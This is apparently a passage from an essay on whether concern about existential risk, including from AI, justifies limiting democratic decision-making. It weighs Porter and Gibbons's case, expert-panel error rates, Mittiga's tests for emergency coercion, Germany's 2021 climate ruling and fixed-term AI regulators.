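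In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons challenge the idea that justice requires equal votes. They use the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Such people would want every earlier generation to have followed principles that kept humanity alive. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always the best way to keep humanity alive, because of voters' ignorance, irrationality and short-sightedness. They would therefore permit experiments with some non-democratic systems.

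Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. A gambler who has not seen the other horses has some reason to doubt that this one will win, even though the others might be worse. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know of a better system, and they accept that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might still favor equal votes. Existential risk makes political experiments more dangerous than the comparison suggests. Porter and Gibbons's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia, and a government that does not have to give up power may be hard to remove if the experiment fails.

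Whoever declares a restriction necessary may be wrong. Suppose voters reject 100 proposed restrictions, ten of which are necessary, and an expert panel judges each one correctly 90% of the time. The panel would impose nine of the ten necessary restrictions, but also nine of the 90 unnecessary ones. Half of what it imposed would do more harm than good, even though its members were honest and unusually accurate, and a panel with a financial or political stake would do worse. Imposing all 18 might still be worthwhile if one of the nine necessary restrictions prevented a catastrophe.

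A possible example comes from Persson and Savulescu's own book, which argues that people should give up their privacy to help prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, complains that they dismiss any moral right to privacy in four pages. They do not consider people who would face discrimination for harmless private behavior, or the many others who would censor themselves once everyone could watch them. Sotala thinks the resulting misery might outweigh that of several nuclear terrorist attacks. He may be wrong, but a government that followed the book would have restricted privacy without considering these harms.

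An emergency may justify more coercion than usual. Mittiga, a political theorist writing about climate change, requires that a coercive measure be necessary, likely to succeed and proportionate to the danger. By these tests, an American pause in AI development would be hard to justify if other countries were likely to carry on, because it would probably not succeed. Mittiga adds that climate action alone could not make a fully authoritarian government like China's legitimate. In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Lazar and Wallace respond to arguments for emergency coercion by claiming that democracies handle emergencies better than autocracies do.

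Courts can protect future people without handing power to a ruler who claims to speak for them. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court found that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, which threatened the freedom of people who would be alive then. It ordered parliament to plan further ahead but left the details to elected politicians. Within months they had moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court's authority came from a constitution that elected politicians had approved and could amend, though only with a two-thirds majority.

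A court of this kind can make a legislature consider people it has ignored, but it cannot easily judge whether a particular AI model is safe. A regulator with a fixed term could make that judgment. It could also impose an unpopular rule that would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Voters would live with the rule for a few years, long enough to see some of its effects, and could still get rid of it. Most of the AI rules under discussion don't require overriding the public, since two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation. Whether anyone has the right to override the public becomes a pressing question mainly for a long and expensive pause.
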